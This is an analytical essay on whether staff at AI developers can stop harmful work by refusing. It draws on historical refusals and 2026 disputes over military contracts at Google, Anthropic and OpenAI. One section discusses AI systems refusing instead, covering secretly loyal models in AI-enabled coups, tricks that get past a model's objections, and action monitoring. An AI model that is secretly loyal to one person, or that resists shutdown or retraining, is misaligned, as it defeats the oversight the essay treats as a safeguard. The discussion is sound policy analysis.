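All these numbers come from companies that sell the systems, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, judged that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging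 such things. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so doubts about the surveys are no reason to assume that AI is speeding up research only a little.

The results on judgement are mixed as well. Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Researchers would still be hard to replace if the benefit of their good decisions far exceeds the harm from their bad ones.

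Agents have also done safety research. Anthropic had them study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

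The power of a refusal depends on how many willing people the company needs to keep going. The invented developer from the previous section has 40 key staff, any 11 of whom can run its main system, so stopping it takes 30 refusals. If agents double what each person can do, six people are enough and stopping it takes 35 refusals. If agents quadruple it, as the median respondent at Anthropic estimated, three people are enough and stopping it takes 38. A company could therefore become very hard to stop while AI still led only a minority of its work.

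That calculation assumes that only output matters and that any three people would together know enough. It also concerns keeping something running, whereas losing staff affects research progress less directly. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* points out that speeding up research labour fivefold would not make AI progress five times as fast, because progress also depends on inputs such as computing power. By the same reasoning, a company that lost half its researchers might keep well over half its pace.

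### Is staff power near its peak?

Lovely thinks automation is ending researchers' power to stop work by refusing to do it. He says researchers at leading AI companies are, for now, irreplaceable in an enormously valuable process, and that without legislation their labour is one of the main constraints on what the industry does. But they spend their days trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, companies will be able to substitute chips for the workers who are most expensive and hardest to replace. He expects this to happen later than the end of 2026, the date some people were predicting, and advises staff to use their leverage while they have it. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, still working under human supervision, is March 2028.

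The Brookings essay predicted the opposite, that AI staff would gain power as the technology became more powerful, because more would depend on what they did. It seems right that the stakes would rise, but a person's importance to an employer depends on what would happen without them, and the essay appeared before agents were doing much of the work.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is a better reason to expect the remaining experts to gain power. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not limit how fast the whole process can go. At Anthropic, agents now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A reviewer who refuses to approve changes might therefore delay more work than a programmer could have by refusing to write them.

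How much power this gives reviewers depends on why the company needs them. The company can't do without human review if agents make serious mistakes that only people can catch, but if it requires review mainly as a precaution, it can drop the requirement when the reviewers refuse, just as it can release a model without its testers. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website, with the rest left for people to catch or miss.

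Knowledge may also become concentrated in fewer people. Chan and colleagues warn that as researchers do less of the work themselves, they could lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The few people who still understood such a system would be hard to replace, and there may be fewer newcomers to learn from them. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and the outlet expected human internships at the company to be scarce.

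If the company needs only three of its 40 staff but keeps them all, the work stops only if almost all of them refuse. If it cuts its staff to the three it needs, any one of them can stop the work. Automation therefore reduces the power of a large group with spare members, but for a time it might greatly increase the power of the few who remain.

The few staff left after automation might be the wrong people to rely on for refusal, because a company that can choose whom to keep will probably not choose those who object most. The last people with a say may also be executives, who were never likely to refuse. Chan and colleagues worry that with far fewer researchers, a handful of people with few internal or external checks could decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities.

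The part of research left to people may also take little time. In 2024, eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a cycle in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation took longer, though both were crucial. If agents take over the implementation, the company would still need researchers with good judgement, but a few willing ones could supply ideas for a great many experiments.

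Lovely's view seems more convincing for most staff. Those who write code or keep experiments running have probably lost some leverage already. Staff who make the main decisions about a large training run may still be gaining leverage, because more work depends on each decision, but that would end if agents learned to make those decisions too. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely highly automated research was. The companies' own figures show fast progress towards it, but not when, or whether, they will get there.

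Staff could try to protect their position by refusing to automate their own work. A company would have to give up more to meet this demand than to meet most others. Lovely expects AI workers to have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to turn those companies away from what they are trying hardest to build.

### Could AI systems refuse instead?

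If AI takes over work from staff, they lose the chance to refuse to do it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this point about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power illegitimately has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. A leader with AI systems that can do those people's jobs needs far less cooperation. If the leader controlled how developers trained the systems, they could even be loyal to the leader alone, perhaps secretly.

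The argument also applies, on a smaller scale, to companies. An executive who wants to train or deploy a model against the staff's judgement currently has to persuade enough of them to help. With automated researchers, she might only have to give the instruction.

Anthropic has tried to preserve some of the check that human refusal has provided. Its constitution for Claude sets out the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help with such a power grab, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude may refuse openly as a conscientious objector, but it should not deceive, sabotage, or resist being shut down or retrained.

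A model's refusal could have advantages over a staff member's. A model has no shares or visa to lose, and it can refuse the first request without waiting to see what others do. If a company depended on the model for most of its research, that research could stop within minutes.

But the company can change a model in ways that it can't change an employee. If a model refuses a task, the company can retrain it, alter its instructions, or use another model that doesn't refuse. Specialists have power because replacing them takes months. With models, that delay could shrink to the time this takes, or to nothing if the company already has a model that will do the work.

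Having many agents also provides less protection than having many employees. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Thirty thousand employees would differ in experience and opinion, and some would probably object to a dangerous order. Agents running the same model are likely to make the same judgement, so one flaw in training, or one trick that gets past the model's objections, could affect them all. An executive can also divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless. Employees can talk to each other and notice what they are building, but an agent may see only its own task and whatever the company chooses to show it.

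Outsiders would also learn less from a model's refusal. When a respected researcher gives up a large salary because she thinks a system is dangerous, regulators have some reason to take her seriously. A model that refuses the same work gives up nothing, and it may be following a rule its developer wrote.

Making the check stronger also creates a safety problem. A model that its developer couldn't override would be a good safeguard against a reckless executive, but a serious danger if the model's own judgement were wrong. Developers are currently working to keep agents under control. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, according to Reuters. Anthropic does mention the possibility that future models might be wise enough to halt AI development if they could not work out how to make their successors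 safe. But it is uncertain whether people could build the tools to tell such models from ones that were slowly getting out of control.

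## When have specialists in other fields stopped something by refusing?

Scarce skill alone can't explain why some refusals by specialists stop an activity and others don't. The American air traffic controllers who went on strike in August 1981 had rare skills that airliners needed to fly safely, but most flights continued and most of the strikers lost their jobs within days. In 2006, two anaesthesiologists withdrew from an execution in California a few hours before it was due to start, and the state has not executed anyone since.

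### The controllers' strike

The controllers' union, PATCO, wanted a $10,000 raise for every controller, a four-day week and full retirement benefits after twenty years. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz put the cost of the union's demands at $770 million in *More Than a Labor Dispute*. The government first offered $40 million and then improved the offer somewhat, but 95% of the union's members voted against the settlement.

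Sources differ on how many controllers walked out on 3 August. *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) gives 10,438, while the National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System* gives about 11,400 out of 17,272. The strike was illegal because the controllers were federal employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who stayed out, about 11,350 people according to Butterworth and colleagues.

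The striking controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had prepared plans for handling 20%, 50% or 75% of normal traffic. FAA World (1981), its staff magazine, describes how managers chose the 50% plan at ten o'clock on the first morning, when they saw that about 30% of the controllers would stay. Within a few days the FAA was handling 75% of normal traffic or more. About 3,000 supervisors helped to run the system, alongside some 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the military. The FAA halved peak-hour traffic at the busiest airports and moved many flights to quieter times. Where many controllers were on strike, it kept planes 50 miles apart instead of 30.

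Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. The FAA had 13,200 fully qualified controllers before the strike, about 3,400 after it, and about 8,300 four years later, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony by an official at the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Controllers had needed four to five years to qualify. The government halved that by waiving a rule on promotions, but only 58% of the new recruits passed the FAA's academy. Broach reports that the agency tested more than 400,000 applicants and did not finish rebuilding until mid-1992.

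The FAA took either a few days or nearly eleven years to replace the strikers, depending on what counts as replacing them. The shorter time decided the strike, because the FAA only needed enough people to keep the disruption tolerable. An AI developer might similarly get by for months with a worse version of a missing team's work.

The government may also have accepted some loss of safety. The NTSB investigated this in the first two months and concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures. But in 1986 the GAO's *Aviation Safety* judged that the system was still less safe than before the strike, despite the FAA's repeated assurances.

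The strike was expensive mostly for those who couldn't grant the union's demands, such as the airlines. Airlines reported losing nearly $30 million a day, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*. At that rate, their losses would have passed the $770 million cost of the demands in 26 days. The government could grant the demands, but it had reasons to resist beyond that cost. Both sides knew that other federal employees would ask for the same if the controllers won. Many strikers had also expected the president to back down, and one said he thought Reagan was bluffing.

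### Doctors and executions

Michael Morales was on death row in California for murdering a seventeen-year-old girl. The state planned to inject him with a sedative, then a drug that would paralyse him, then one that would stop his heart. His lawyers argued that he might be conscious when the later drugs took effect, and pointed to state records suggesting that at least six prisoners might have been. If he was conscious, the paralysis could hide his pain. On 14 February 2006, a week before the execution date, federal judge Jeremy Fogel told the state either to use only sedatives or to have an anaesthesiologist present to make sure that Morales was unconscious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Change in Lethal Injections Ordered*.

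Human Rights Watch reports that the state first proposed the prison's warden, who had no medical background, for this job. After the judge rejected the warden, the state found two anaesthesiologists. They withdrew hours before the execution, when they learned that they might have to assist with it directly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* traces their concerns to language in the courts' opinions that they had not understood. Fogel later said there had been "a disconnect" between what the doctors expected and what the courts did.

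Fogel then let the state try again that evening with the sedative alone, provided that a licensed medical professional injected it inside the execution chamber. Two hours before the rescheduled time, the state gave up. In the Los Angeles Times' *State Halts Execution to Review Procedure*, a prison spokesman says that the state could not find a medical professional willing to give the injection. But he also says that the warden thought it unethical to approach people who might be risking their licences, so it is unclear how many the state had asked.

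The doctors' refusal only had to last a day, because Morales's death warrant expired at midnight. Prosecutors would then have had to ask a court for a new date, and the request might have gone to the judge who had sentenced Morales and now believed he should not die. Thousands of other people had the necessary skills, but the state had only hours to find one.

The doctors also risked much less by refusing than the controllers, for whom refusal was the dangerous choice. The doctors could refuse and go back to their ordinary work, whereas taking part might have damaged their careers. The American Medical Association and the associations of American anaesthesiologists and Californian doctors all opposed participation in executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*.

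Still, the doctors had this power only because of the court order. California's usual procedure did not require medical staff to check whether the prisoner was unconscious, so before 14 February no anaesthesiologist could have stopped an execution by declining to attend. The two doctors caused the first delay, but judges and politicians were responsible for most of the twenty years without executions that followed. After further hearings, Fogel ruled in December 2006 that the state's procedure could lead to unconstitutional executions. Governor Schwarzenegger promised to fix it immediately, but executions did not resume, and in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom declared an official moratorium.

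Other states managed without anaesthesiologists. In 2008 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar three-drug procedure in Kentucky. There, an emergency medical technician and a phlebotomist (someone trained to draw blood) inserted the needles, and the warden and deputy warden watched for signs that the prisoner was still conscious. This was much like the arrangement Fogel had rejected. In 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to use an anaesthesiologist, but the state could not find one. The doctors did not change their minds, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year, and Missouri resumed executions in 2009.

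### A pause in biology

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that this recombinant DNA might produce a dangerous microbe. In April the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues met at MIT and drafted an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The letter appeared in July. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that allowed the research to resume.

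Any laboratory with the technique could have done the experiments, so a single group that ignored the letter would have defeated its purpose. Several things probably made it easier to comply. The letter covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, mainly those involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Scientists could do other work in the meantime, and they knew the conference was coming. An academic who did a forbidden experiment also had little to gain, because publishing it would reveal the breach.

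The biologists did not have to overcome an employer, either. They gave up experiments they themselves wanted to do, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences had already asked for advice on the hazards. The pause is therefore good evidence that a field can agree to stop for about seven months, but weaker evidence about what happens when a company wants the work to continue.

In December 2024, 38 scientists made a comparable appeal in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. The scientists asked that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extremely dangerous, and that funders not support attempts to make them.

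This request has no end date, which makes it more demanding than Berg's. But it came at least a decade before the scientists expected anyone to be able to make a mirror bacterium, so few people had to abandon an experiment they were ready to do, though some signatories did give up a goal they had been working towards. Agreement could become harder to maintain once the work is feasible and somebody expects to profit from it.

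### Keeping fission secret

The National Library of Medicine calls the 1974 moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compared it to an earlier attempt at self-policing, when a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of German hands. The physicists were not refusing to do research, since they wanted to keep working and withhold their results. But their attempt depended on the same kind of agreement, and it failed in 1939 before succeeding in 1940.

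When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, it starts a chain reaction, which could power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about this possibility for years. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only in private. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes what happened when Szilard tried again in New York after the discovery of fission.

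Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's proposal for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

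By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends finally cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Other American groups had started to agree.

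Joliot refused. He believed in open science, but his team also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which seemed to come from a couple of refugees with little standing at Columbia. If another group published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen a news release that wrongly suggested an American laboratory had already announced their result. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had published before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

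Szilard still wanted to withhold publication. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. Szilard's colleagues disagreed and published too. In April the French estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to approach their governments.

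A year later, with Europe at war, Szilard had more success. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his doctoral thesis. Fermi and Anderson had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to keep the chain reaction going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the finding secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

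These were still individual decisions. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step in making plutonium. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review fission papers before journals printed them. Smyth dates Breit's proposal for the committee to April, and Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. Weart writes that the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research within a few weeks of the journal editors' agreement. The government had declined to act, and an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

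The war made physicists more willing to cooperate, but the new arrangement was also easier to keep. In 1939 Szilard had needed every capable laboratory in several countries to agree, and one refusal was enough to ruin the plan. In 1940 he mainly needed the Americans, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal. Breit also promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original dates of their papers. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up more than established ones. The credit came late, and APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the papers.

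### The boycott of Star Wars

In the 1980s physicists refused to work on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars. The project was supposed to develop defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space, and its office tried to recruit university researchers. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society.

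About 6,500 scientists had signed a year later, 3,700 of them university faculty and 2,800 graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut, an organiser, later put the total at nearly 7,000, including almost 60% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Physicists in a telephone survey of 549 chosen at random also opposed SDI by nearly two to one, Physics Today (1986) reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed space weapons, had commissioned the survey.

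But the project did not need most physicists. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, claimed that the vast majority of the signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Physics Today gives some evidence that people in more relevant fields were more willing to take part. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty, especially those working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, had expressed interest in SDI contracts.

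The office also said it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. On those figures, applicants could have withdrawn 2,700 proposals and still left enough to use up the money. The remaining 300 might have been worse, but far more of the willing researchers would have had to sign the pledge before the office ran short of proposals.

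The signers also hoped to influence Congress by denying the project the prestige of their universities. Funding is a rough measure of whether they did, and it grew for several years after the pledge began. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* shows that Congress provided $1.4 billion for the 1985 budget year, $2.8 billion for 1986 and $3.2 billion for 1987, and that the amount kept rising to $4.0 billion in 1990.

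The Strategic Defense Initiative grew more slowly than Reagan wanted. Congress provided about a third less than he requested for 1987, compared with 22% less for 1985, before physicists pledged to refuse the program's money. The pledge may have contributed to the larger cut. But Reagan had also raised his request from $1.8 billion to $4.8 billion in two years, and Congress might well have refused some of that even without the pledge.

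### The right to stop a drill

All these refusals required people to persuade others, or at least risk standing alone. Some industries have tried to avoid this by giving every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems dangerous until somebody has checked it. Workers don't need a majority or their manager's permission to use it, because the employer has agreed in advance to stop, at least on paper.

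Workers on the Deepwater Horizon, an offshore drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, held this right in April 2010. They were preparing to leave a well they had just drilled for the oil company BP. They tested whether the cement at the bottom had sealed the well by lowering the pressure inside and watching for a response. Pressure kept building again in the drill pipe, which they should have recognized as a sign that oil or gas was getting in. They settled on a harmless explanation, treated the test as passed and carried on. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed eleven people.

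A joint investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator found in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout. Fear may have played a part. In a survey taken about a month before the accident, 46% of the crew members who answered thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions, although it also rated the rig's safety management as fairly strong in many ways. On the crucial test, however, the people in charge seem to have believed that the well was safe, and a right to stop dangerous work could not help them while they misunderstood the danger.

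Stopping would have cost far less than the disaster, since the rig cost roughly $1 million a day to operate and the disaster eventually cost BP more than $60 billion. But the crew could see the cost of a delay and, if they trusted the test, had no reason to expect a disaster.

In 2013 the US government legally required offshore oil and gas operators to have procedures for stop-work authority. These must let everyone on site stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk or danger to people, property or the environment. One designated person on the facility can restart the work after deciding that the danger has passed, and must record that decision in writing.

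The rule is narrower than it may sound to people who have proposed a similar right at AI developers. It works best when one person can point to a particular hazard, such as an unsafe pressure reading, and another can check it. A researcher who thinks a new model might cause harm in a year's time would find it much harder to show that the danger was imminent or to say when it had passed.

### Comparing the cases

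The table compares these cases with the conditions for an effective refusal. The attempts of 1939 and 1940 have separate rows because circumstances changed so much between them. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Work mattered soon | Enough people refused | Replacement was slow | Demand was cheap to grant | Refusers could hold out | Nobody undid the refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
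| Controllers, 1981 | Yes | No | Only for full service | No | No | No | Strike failed; recovery took until 1992 |
| Anaesthesiologists, 2006 | Yes | Yes, for one day | Yes, given the deadline | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes, in California | Execution stopped; none since in the state |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Yes | Yes, since nobody else would do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pause of about seven months |
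| Fission results, 1939 | Yes | No | No | No, for the French | No | No | Failed within weeks |
| Fission results, 1940 | Yes | Yes, in America | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wartime secrecy |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No clear effect |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes | Nobody did | Untested | Yes | On paper | Untested | Well blew out |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether enough people refused. In each failure, somebody else was willing and able to continue, whether a supervisor who could use the radar, a laboratory in Paris or an engineer who wanted a grant. Asking for little also seems to help. The successful refusers asked for a delay or for secrecy, while the controllers wanted $770 million and the SDI signers wanted the government to give up a major weapons programme. The demand needed on the Deepwater Horizon was also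 small, but nobody made it.

Rare skill explains much less of the results. The controllers took longest to replace and lost most completely. None of the successful groups defeated a determined employer simply because it couldn't find anyone else. The biologists in 1974 and the American physicists in 1940 mainly had to persuade each other. California wanted to go ahead, but a federal judge had barred it from doing so without medical staff.

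Six chosen cases cannot show how often refusal works. They are famous partly because their results were dramatic, whereas a manager who quietly drops a project after a few engineers object, or a driller who prevents an accident by stopping work for an hour, may leave no record. With so few cases, other explanations also fit. For example, each successful refusal had the support of an institution that the people involved were inclined to respect or had to obey: a court, the National Academy of Sciences, or the journals in which physicists needed to publish.

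## Have AI staff stopped military and government uses of their work?

AI staff have protested against military work for most of a decade, but they have rarely refused to do it. Thousands have signed letters and some have resigned. The clearest case of a group refusing a task is still the nine Google engineers who would not build the air gap in 2018. Google gave up one military contract after that year's protests, but in 2026 it signed a much broader agreement despite objections from hundreds of employees.

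### Project Maven

More than 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage project, and several resigned. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, credits this pressure with eventually forcing Google to abandon the contract. But the people who signed kept working, and those who withdrew their labour by resigning were too few to disrupt a company of Google's size.

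The nine engineers also withheld work, but the drone project could continue without the air gap. Their refusal may have mattered mostly as a warning that some staff would do more than sign a petition.

Google did not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. In 2018 it had published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes that these principles led Google to drop its bid for a separate $10 billion contract (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

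The protesters kept their employer out of Maven for some years, but the Pentagon continued the project. Lovely reports that Palantir took over the contract and that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. The military has reportedly used the system for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

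### The Nimbus dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a contract worth about $1.2 billion, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 Google employees who opposed it held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days. The workers' campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, put the total at about 50. According to the newsletter HR NEWS, Google confirmed the further dismissals but did not say at the time how many there were.

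Google said that everyone it fired had been directly involved in disrupting its offices and that the protest had made other employees feel unsafe. Some of the fired employees said many in the group had not entered the buildings. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, but no outcome has become public.

A sit-in withholds some work, but it puts pressure on a company mainly through disruption and publicity. Google evidently thought it could manage without the employees who took part, and it kept the contract.

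Nimbus may have been harder to leave than Maven. HR NEWS describes a 2020 email in which a Google lawyer warned that the winning bidder would have to accept non-negotiable terms that favoured the Israeli government. Journalists later reported that the contract stops Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products. Abdalla (2025) writes in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* that technology companies have begun to accept clauses that prevent them from cancelling a contract in response to staff pressure. Staff therefore need to object before their employer signs such a contract, because any managers they persuade afterwards would have to break it.

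In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, or 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to deny military users access to its technology and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. Google replied in the press that it followed its AI principles and that its Israeli contract was not aimed at sensitive military work. One employee said leaders had given no meaningful response, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. In February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

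### Anthropic's refusal and the letters of February 2026

Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision. The company had signed a contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, for classified use of its model Claude. The contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without a human operator. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both restrictions by 27 February, and Amodei declined.

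President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed six months to phase them out. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Lovely, the US government had previously used that label only on companies tied to its adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Anthropic had the kind of bargaining power that staff would need. Claude was the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified operations, and replacing it would take at least three months, according to an estimate quoted in Wilkins's *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration*. The company could also afford to lose $200 million, since investors valued it at $380 billion. Its refusal kept its restrictions in place but could not stop the Pentagon from looking for a supplier with fewer restrictions.

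Staff at other companies tried to stop their employers from becoming that supplier. Labour groups representing more than 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged those companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms as well, though that figure does not measure how many people would have stopped work. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI also signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

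The day before the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement protected those red lines, but some analysts found large loopholes in it.

This was an unusually good moment for a joint refusal. The Pentagon was about to lose its only supplier of a frontier model for classified work, and it could not have found a replacement if staff at every other developer had refused to help. But the refusal would have needed staff at nearly all of those developers to join, including Elon Musk's xAI, which later signed an agreement with the Pentagon too. There is also no sign that the OpenAI employees who signed the letter stopped work when their company made its agreement.

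### Google signs

Turner, who was still at DeepMind that winter, thought about tactics much as bargaining theory suggests. He expected Google to ignore sit-ins, strikes and even the resignation of a hundred ordinary research engineers. He thought a few people who were hard to replace could do more, and that one might be enough. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

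About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the red lines. Several senior colleagues indicated privately that they would stand with Dean if he confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner had lunch with Dean in March, hoping he would threaten to leave.

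Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the agreement would have contained at least some binding restrictions. The guess is reasonable but not strong, since Google might have ignored the threat. If Turner is right, nobody tried the tactic he thought most likely to work. Dean has since left Google after 27 years to start his own AI company, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. His departure doesn't really test Turner's theory, because it came after the deal and Dean was not demanding anything.

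The 2018 protests still had some influence. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract under pressure from staff. The legal brief added to their worries that it might back out again. A company known for giving in to staff can therefore lose business, and its customers have a reason to demand contracts it cannot leave, like the Nimbus contract.

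In late April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google still signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers this wording non-binding. Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions.

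Google's managers could still turn down military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, the company had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources.

At least one person stopped working over the April agreement. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, began what she called a personal sick-out the day after the agreement was announced, using sick leave and holiday to stay off work. She had helped organise a demonstration outside the lab's office in February.

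### The union and the research strikes

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier developer. In a vote open only to DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), 98% supported unionising. The employees asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 people.

They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Managers could grant this more easily than the other demands, because they could usually find someone else to do the work.

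Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public body that mediates in workplace disputes. The recognition request covered bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Business strategy is understood to fall outside such bargaining, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. A recognised union might therefore have no formal right to negotiate over the contracts that led many members to join, though it could still help them organise.

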